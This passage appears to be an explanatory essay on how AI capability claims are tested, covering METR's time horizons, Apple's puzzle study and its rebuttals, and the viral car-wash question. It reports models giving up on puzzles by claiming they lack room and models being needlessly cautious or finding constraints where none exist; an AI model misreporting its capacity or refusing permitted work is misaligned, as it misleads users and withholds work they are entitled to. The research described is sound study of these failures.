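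In practice, a bigger worry is that the test may excuse too much. Some of the models that Datta and colleagues asked to count letters answered "1" nearly every time. Since these answers hardly changed with the question, the behavioural test would class most of them as non-attempts, and the evaluator would discard them. But we would also expect a model that can't count to give the same answer to everything. Harding and Sharadin offer some protection against this by advising caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, and by suggesting that evaluators examine its internal states in such cases. Evaluators should at least report how many answers they discarded.

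The account also helps determine whether fine-tuning reveals a competence or adds one. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so a fine-tuned model is strictly a different model. Still, if the model needs very little extra training to succeed at a task, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. By this standard, the improvement in number comparisons after fine-tuning supports the claim that the original models could compare numbers, and the support is stronger if the improvement took less training.

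### Typical cases and worst cases

Typical-case evaluation measures a model's success rate over a stated range of ordinary inputs. Worst-case evaluation asks whether any input in a stated set makes the model fail. If *s*(*x*) is 1 when the model succeeds on input *x* and 0 when it fails, then

typical-case score = average of *s*(*x*) over inputs drawn from the range,

worst-case score = smallest *s*(*x*) over all inputs in the set.

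An image classifier can have a typical-case score of 0.95 on ordinary photographs and a worst-case score of 0 when tiny changes to those photographs are allowed.

Typical-case scores suit decisions in which mistakes do little harm and somebody will notice them. Someone choosing a model to sort holiday photographs or to suggest code that a programmer will test mainly needs to know how often it is right. Worst-case evaluation is needed when other people choose inputs to cause a failure, as they do with a filter for banned content. Attackers pick inputs from outside the ordinary range, so the average over that range is of little use. Worst-case evaluation is also needed when a single failure would do more harm than all the successes could make up for.

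A hospital that uses a model to suggest doses would want both a high success rate over ordinary patients and a guarantee that the model never suggests a lethal dose. Guarantees are easier to check when the set of possible inputs is small. A tester can run all 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, but can't run every photograph that a person would recognise.

For harmful abilities, a success is the decisive evidence. Harding and Sharadin note that even a single case of a model producing hate speech may be a worry. One example proves that the model can do it and refutes the guarantee that it never will. A single failure at a dangerous task is little comfort, because it doesn't show that the model is incapable of the task.

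### A high score without competence

A high success rate is not always evidence of competence, even when the range of inputs is clear and the test is fair. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game it calls cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a seven-column grid until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column.

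Now take a guesser that picks one of the seven columns at random every time, whatever has happened in the game. With *n* rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to *n* disks, so there are (*n* + 1)⁷ possible states of the board. In *n*⁷ of them no column is full, and any move is legal. The share of states in which the guesser can't go wrong is therefore

(*n* ÷ (*n* + 1))⁷.

This comes to 34 per cent on the ordinary six-row board and 99.3 per cent on a board with 1,000 rows. The guesser uses no information about the board in either case, and its score rises only because full columns become rarer.

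Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if it gets the set of legal next moves exactly right after every possible sequence of moves. Their proof covers this guarantee but not the matching reliability claim, that a model with nearly perfect next moves has recovered nearly all the rules. A model that is right in 99 per cent of states may have recovered almost all of the rules or, like the guesser, none of them.

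Vafa and colleagues suggest a harder test, which compares two different boards. If column 3 has room for four more disks on one board and five on the other, the same next moves may be legal on both, with the difference showing only after several more disks. The test uses sequences of moves that are legal on one board but become illegal on the other at the last move. In one example, the shortest such sequence has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the two boards. A model's recall is the share of the distinguishing sequences that it treats as possible on the first board and impossible on the second. The guesser treats every sequence as possible on every board, so its recall is always 0. They then used tests of this kind on their model of Manhattan taxi rides.

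Scoring whole games would also have revealed the guesser's lack of competence, because the last disk can go into only one column and the guesser picks that column one time in seven. The guesser also lacks competence under the conditional account of capability. It picks column 3 just as often after the column has filled up as before, so its moves are not attempts at legal play. Anyone who cites a success rate as evidence of competence should first work out what a guesser that ignores the input would score on the same test.

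### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes what is probably the best-known reliability claim about current models. It measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them, runs each model about six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. In the simplest version, with *p* the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*,

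log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* is higher for more capable models, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, the *t* at which *p* is one half, is 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. On the original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

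That is fast progress in usual performance on this kind of work, but a 50 per cent success rate is too low for many uses. As an invented example, suppose a model has even odds of success on 16-hour tasks, and those odds halve each time task length doubles. It would then reach 80 per cent (odds of four to one) on 4-hour tasks, and 99 per cent on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR gives no 99 per cent horizon, partly because estimating one would need far more tasks. METR (2026) warned in a note on the measure's limitations that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, and that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more.

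The 50 per cent success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same clustering across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, and each attempt were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. A failure is therefore a good reason to expect the model to fail again on the same task, but a much weaker reason to expect it to fail on other tasks of the same length.

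Comparisons between horizons also need care. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The stated range leaves out a lot of work. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve using a computer by sight, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

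Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons Naam derives from METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the horizons from a separate index of model capability. But estimation error alone probably doesn't explain gaps that large, and METR itself expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A long horizon is therefore good evidence about well-specified software tasks but weak evidence about a job that consists mostly of other work.

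## Checking whether something other than incompetence caused the failure

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although in the story Noah took them. Early and small language models often made the same mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues use it as an example of an error that can have a specific cause and need not mean that a general ability is missing. Here the cause is the wording, which makes it easy to answer before checking the name.

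The misleading wording is an auxiliary factor, a cause of failure that is not part of the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds that affect language models: extra task demands, limits on the computation a model can do while answering, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

Someone who admires a model can nearly always think of such an explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it leads to a prediction. If an auxiliary factor caused the failure, performance should recover when a tester removes that factor and leaves the rest of the task as hard as before. For example, people who know the story should say "Noah" when asked simply who took the animals on the Ark. The tester also has to make sure that the change doesn't solve the task for the model. A prompt that contains the answer would restore performance even in a model with no competence.

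### What a task demands besides the competence

In 2024, Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether language models are sensitive to English grammar. One was to ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Across models of different sizes, comparing probabilities often gave better results. Asking for a judgement adds a demand, because a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without being able to judge sentences by it. Removing that demand raised the scores even though the model still had to favour the grammatical sentence, which suggests that the demand caused some of the failures. But this supports only the claim that the models track grammar, and a model used to mark essays would also need to judge sentences.

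Sometimes only one side of a comparison faces the extra demand. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Lampinen replied that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those in the human tests. The examples more likely showed the models what the task was than taught them about agreement, because a handful of sentences is very little to learn agreement from. Firestone's principles for comparing people with image classifiers guard against the same kind of mismatch.

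A dispute over letter-string analogies is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet. In an alphabet beginning x, y, l, k, w, f, z, t, for instance, if xyl becomes xyw, then kwf becomes kwt. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

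Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires a model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to count too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, which probably makes counting easier for them. If Webb and colleagues are right, a model that uses an interpreter only to count positions, and still has to find the rule itself, should do about as well with the shuffled alphabet as with the normal one. If the model instead wrote a program to search for the rule, its success would not show whether they are right.

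People usually excuse a model for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" on the grounds that tokens hide the letters. If tokens were the only cause, the model should count correctly when the word is written with a hyphen between all its letters. Probes by Datta and colleagues suggest that tokens were only part of the cause in the models they tested.

### Too little computation

A language model does a fixed amount of computation in each pass through its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show theoretically that many step-by-step problems need more than one pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, gets an extra pass for every token it writes. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer.

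An experimental model called Huginn shows that extra computation can turn failure into success. Geiping and colleagues designed it to repeat part of its internal computation as many times as a tester chooses, without writing out intermediate steps. One question described somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", which is wrong, but after more it favoured "glow sticks". The weights and the question were the same both times, so the extra computation must have made the difference.

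The effect can be very large on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. The task required looking up and adding each number, but no planning. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. R1 also had extra training, so this comparison isolates the effect of extra room to work less well than the one with Huginn.

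The content of the written steps may matter less than it seems to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. This supports the idea that a lack of computation causes failures, but it is also a reason not to treat a chain of thought as a reliable record of why a model failed.

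### Interference between mechanisms

The third kind of auxiliary factor is a competing process inside the model. Nanda and colleagues found an example in the small model that learned wrap-around addition using rotations around a circle. For a time after this general circuit had formed, answers the model had memorised earlier kept interfering, and it still did badly on new sums. Its scores improved when further training removed the memorised answers. We would expect this if interference had caused the errors, although the training may also have changed other parts of the network.

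Zhong and colleagues later found that even a fully trained model of this sort can contain several methods, and a cruder one may interfere with a better one. Something similar could be happening in the language model from the study of repeated tokens, where a block overwrites a correct count.

If interference from another part of the model caused a failure, the model may still contain a working method for the task. But the failure counts against the claim that the model usually gets the task right, because users get the whole model and can't switch off the part that interferes.

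### Apple's puzzles

All of this came up in a dispute that began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough. The team, from Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.
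- Checker Jumping: make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides by sliding or jumping along a line, in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without a long chain of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both on the largest ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

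Two details suggested that the problem was worse than trouble sustaining long solutions. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Puzzles with shorter solutions could also be harder. Claude could make over 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong at about the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing may be scarcer in the training data.

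Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) but acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers to do such tedious work for them.

### Output limits

The best-known reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen's first objection was that the models had run out of room. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for *n* disks takes roughly

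10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

Writing out the Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. In some outputs, the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials.

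The same formula gives only 2,550 tokens for eight disks, so the actual token limit can't explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stop because they misjudge how many tokens they have left. Shojaee and colleagues reply that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically comes at around move 40 or 50 of 255. If a model had only stopped early, its list would contain no wrong moves. The programs don't resolve the dispute either, because writing out a famous algorithm is a different task from following it for hundreds of moves.

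In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time and began each new prompt from the position it had reached. No single answer had to be long, but the model still broke down at around eight disks, so output limits don't explain its failure. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks onwards and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

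Lawsen's fallback explanation, that models misjudge their limits, fits some other models better. In *Lost in Context* (2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles that fitted within their token limits. A panel of language models then sorted the failures into wrong attempts and cases where the model gave up, claiming it lacked the capacity or room. Giving up accounted for 73 per cent of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but only 11 per cent for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

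A model that claims to be short of room might be unable to solve the puzzle anyway, so the percentages alone don't establish the cause of failure. Igbinedion and colleagues therefore tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning a model on correct solutions that contained no such claims. This cut the behaviour by more than half, and the model became more accurate than one fine-tuned on all the correct solutions. Both versions had learned from correct solutions, so practice at the puzzle probably doesn't account for the difference in accuracy. The behaviour is therefore a good explanation for many of the older Claude model's failures, but a poor one for Gemini's.

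### Impossible puzzles

Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team had counted every attempt at those sizes as a failure, but failing to solve an impossible puzzle is no evidence against a model.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. Performance recovered once the flaw in the test was gone, so the flaw is a good explanation for the earlier failures. But the recovery is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the large puzzles used a boat for four. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time while every actor stays with the right agent, so a solution for 100 pairs takes about 200 trips but hardly any planning.

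Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs, from a revised version of their study. They also pointed out that their models had mostly collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve that one, but had the most trouble with four and especially five pairs using a three-person boat, where very few sequences of trips are safe. So the impossible puzzles explain the most dramatic failures, but the models also have a smaller, real weakness on solvable ones.

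### Why supplying the algorithm did not help

Shojaee and colleagues also put a complete algorithm in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same problem size as before. They found this surprising because working out a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out.

Some critics replied that the models already knew the famous algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so giving it to them could not help. The team then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and got a similar result. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends, so following it still requires a search. The Tower of Hanoi result is more informative because that algorithm produces every move directly. It suggests that the models failed for some reason other than lacking a method.

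They may have failed because small errors add up. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect solution for *n* disks is then

*p* to the power (2ⁿ − 1).

With *p* = 0.997, this comes to 68 per cent for seven disks, 46 per cent for eight, 22 per cent for nine and 5 per cent for ten. Accuracy collapses even though the model is equally good at each move. For the same reason, short prompts would not necessarily have helped Gemini, which still had to make 255 correct moves in a row.

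A constant error rate doesn't fit all the evidence, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten. Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose as their adding task went on, partly because models without a chain of thought made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism that produces a sharper drop. At each step a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, and it also picks up a little from the tokens that don't. In a long, repetitive task these small errors accumulate, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their theory, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

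1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *r* measures how noisy the model is. If *r* is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 steps, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200.

To test this, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the opening moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The prompt gave a rule for finding the right disk at every move, and they shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the predicted curve. But a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many things, and this one completely failed to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition. An experiment with multiplication is more persuasive because they reduced the supposed cause. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place, which makes the digits harder to confuse, and Flash then did better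 than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

Engineers can also design around accumulating errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi into very small steps and completes more than a million moves, enough for 20 disks, without a mistake. That success reflects the whole system, including the parts its designers built around the language model.

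Whether accumulated slips count as something other than incompetence depends on the claim being tested. They do if the claim is that a model knows how to solve the puzzle, and Sinha and colleagues argue that people should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. But if the claim is that the model can carry out a long procedure without help, the slips are the incompetence in question.

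### Newer models

Models released since the Apple study tend to fail at higher difficulty, but they still fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had collapsed. GPT-5 Pro was among those that collapsed, but it did much better than the rest on logic puzzles and lasted longest at Checker Jumping. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable at River Crossing. No model could solve the hardest two-jug water-measuring puzzles.

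Utsho and colleagues argue that the sudden collapses point to pattern matching, because a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. But a small, steady error rate also produces a sudden collapse when each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, as a formula in their own paper shows. They also marked an answer wrong if it had a formatting error or exceeded the token limit. Their results therefore show how far these models get under those conditions, but not how many of the failures had a cause other than incompetence.

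In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results wrong, blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, which is strong evidence against any general inability to solve hard problems. It is weaker evidence about long, exact execution, because finding a proof is a different task from making a thousand routine moves without a slip. The models that Utsho and colleagues tested are older than GPT-5.5, so their failures don't contradict Bubeck's claim. Running the same puzzles on newer models without tools would test it, and Bubeck agreed that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

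Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group has published findings similar to Apple's, defends the concern behind the study. He thinks people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that Apple found the maximum number of steps the models' training had prepared them to follow, and that this limit has risen unevenly in newer models.

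A model that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program instead of making each move itself. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow this, for the same reason that a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration. The ban is an auxiliary factor for someone who only wants the puzzle solved, and lifting it restores performance. The failures without tools are the relevant ones when a model is needed to follow a long procedure that nobody has turned into code.

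## Measuring how far a failure extends

In February 2026 a question went around social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The person who started it had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home (Jo, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that AI sceptics on social media took such answers as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent.

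Four wrong answers establish that the failure happens. They leave open how often it happens and which other questions it affects.

### Repeating the question

Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 of them the question once each, and 11 gave the right answer, "drive". It then asked each model ten more times. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 5 models were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 gave mixed answers. Perplexity's Sonar was right in the first round but wrong in all ten repeats, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 was wrong at first but right in six of the ten repeats.

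Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If a model is right with probability *p* each time, it gets ten in a row with probability *p*¹⁰. For *p* = 0.74 this is about 5 per cent, so ten correct answers don't rule out a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. Likewise, ten wrong answers don't rule out a model that is right a quarter of the time.

When the polling company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two choices, 71.5 per cent said "drive", although many people had assumed that any human would. Some of the rest may have tapped a button without thinking, or taken the question to be about whether so short a trip is worth driving. GPT-5 got seven out of ten right, which is close to the human figure but probably means something different. People who notice that the car has to come along would presumably say "drive" every time, so the human figure mostly reflects how many people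 notice, while GPT-5's reflects one system answering the same question inconsistently.

Models sometimes gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to needing the car. In the first round, Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Wunderlich concludes that models often have the capability but that a rule of thumb about short distances overrides it. The mixed scores support this conclusion for the 15 inconsistent models. Wunderlich also suggests that better context can help, and Opper sells tools for supplying it.

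Context can also lower a model's success rate. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ten-line prompt that told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a later check. When Jo put the same instructions inside two versions of the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, accuracy was 0 and 30 per cent, with 20 trials each. Jo attributes the drop to other instructions in the longer prompt, such as one to lead with specifics, which pushed the model to answer before it had reasoned. In one case it began with "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. A success rate therefore applies to a question in a particular setting, and an auxiliary factor such as whether the answer comes before the reasoning can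 change it completely.

### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, started with seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. Instead of collecting answers, they computed a score:

*s* = log *P*(walk) − log *P*(drive).

A positive score means the model favours walking, and a negative score means it favours driving. The distance to the car wash ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, as did the distance to a coffee shop, a trip that doesn't require a car. If a model treated bringing the car as a requirement, its car-wash score would be negative at every distance, because walking would leave the car behind.

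None of the seven models behaved like that. In each one, the car-wash score fell smoothly as the distance grew, much as the coffee score did, but from a lower starting point. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. It began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car shifted the model somewhat towards driving, but its answer still depended mainly on distance.

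GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving at the test question's 100 metres. Disappointingly, this was because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, at +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, which made them negative at every distance, although they still fell as the distance grew.

Li and colleagues read these scores before the models had written any reasoning, so the curves show the models' immediate preferences. Reasoning might change those preferences, but not always for the better. In Opper's test, where models also had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of ten attempts.

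### Varying the question

To find out whether the failure was limited to car washes, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday decisions and ran each one ten times on each of 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated constraint conflicted with an obvious consideration such as distance or price. The models got 84.2 per cent of these right on average, so the failure did not extend to most hidden constraints.

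The models did much worse when an object had to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. Accuracy on these "presence" constraints was 61.5 per cent, compared with 82 to 93 per cent for the other kinds, such as a closed shop or a sofa too heavy to carry. Accuracy also rose as the misleading cue weakened, from 70 to 84 per cent across 19 scenarios that each came in three versions. In one scenario, for example, the distance to the car wash increased from 50 metres to 2 miles. *BrainBench* (2026), a separate set of brainteasers, has a category for similar physical constraints, on which accuracy averaged 40 per cent.

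### Why right answers can mislead

A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash may answer "drive" because the car has to be there to be washed, or because it favours driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. Li and colleagues suggest distinguishing these two cases by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that responds to the constraint should now recommend walking, while one with a fixed preference will still recommend driving.

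They turned this idea into a benchmark of 100 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in a pair differ in one fact, such as whether somebody has to move a couch or a lamp, and changing that fact removes the constraint. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the better action in each scenario and the change reversed which action was better. Ten models answered each scenario seven times.

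If the cautious choice is the action that respects the constraint, a model's selectivity is

*S* = *P*(cautious choice when the constraint applies) − *P*(cautious choice when it does not).

A model that always adapts scores 1. A model that always drives scores 0, and so does one that always walks or picks at random. For two of the models tested, this gives

Claude Opus 4.6: 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82

GPT-5.4: 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

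On the ordinary test, which includes only questions where the constraint applies, Opus 4.6 has a perfect score and GPT-5.4 is 8 points behind. On the pairs, Opus 4.6 was needlessly cautious 18 per cent of the time, and the gap between the two models widens to 21 points. All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a constraint, so the ordinary test overstated every model's competence. On the paired score, Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. The human raters' selectivity was 0.87, which only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded, by 0.01. This figure is probably a little high, because the same ratings decided which pairs to keep.

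How much needless caution matters depends on the claim being judged. A user who only wants advice that works may not care, since someone who drives to buy a gift card still comes home with it. But a needless "drive" counts as much as a mistaken "walk" against the claim that a model takes the constraint into account.

### Fixes that mostly did not work

Li and colleagues tested four models with three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations, only telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04.

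Listing the conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. On the pairs, however, it barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when a constraint applied and made needless caution more common, so selectivity fell by 0.04. The two benchmarks differ in format and scoring, and Li and colleagues can't attribute the conflicting results to any one difference.

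A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 because the model began to find constraints in questions that had none. Its accuracy on questions with a constraint hardly changed, so a test made up only of those questions would not have shown the problem.

Automatic grading can go wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers and told it which constraint the scenario was about. In versions of the scenario without that constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

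The team tried only one wording of each instruction, so a different prompt might work better. Models that missed a constraint could often use it once it was pointed out. Telling Llama 4 Scout that the couch was far too heavy to carry, or the equivalent in other scenarios, raised its accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant remark of similar length. Much of its trouble was therefore in noticing the constraint.

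### Newer models

In *I want to wash my car*, Opper later put the original question once to each of four newer models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 recommended walking, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended driving. Claude Opus 4.6 had been right ten times out of ten, but one answer from Opus 4.8 is too few to tell whether it is worse at the question than Opus 4.6 or was unlucky.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded the impossible part with numbers that suggest a calculation. Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined the request 54.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Their predecessors, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4,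 did so 44.5 and 41.2 per cent of the time. The team had selected requests that made a strong model fail, so the results don't measure how often these models fail in everyday use. They are better evidence that the weakness persists and that newer models are somewhat less prone to it.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the four models answered correctly in more than 90 per cent of the retested failures. But the researchers retested only cases in which a model had mentioned the problem and then complied anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 13 per cent of the requests. On another 41 per cent, which the experiment doesn't cover, it did the task without mentioning any problem.

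Telling a model to check first whether the task was possible also made it avoid many more traps. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Pairing each request with a possible one would show whether the instruction helped models tell possible tasks from impossible ones or just made them object more often.

### Definitions and examples that disagree

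In their study of potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues measured a failure by comparing a model's definition of a concept with its use of the concept, which ought to agree. They trust a person's correct definition because human misunderstandings are regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

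The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because the argument depends on how models differ from people, and the car wash poll showed that people can score well below what everyone expects. Mancoridis and colleagues do address a related worry, that a definition alone is too easy a test. They also required models to judge several examples correctly before crediting them with the concept, and performance on further examples improved only modestly.

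The post objects to the scoring as well. Guessing whether an example is valid gets half the answers right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to make a score of 1 equivalent to guessing. Their figure of 0.55 therefore means about 27 per cent of the answers were wrong. The post also halves the figures for producing and editing examples, although the study had not doubled those.

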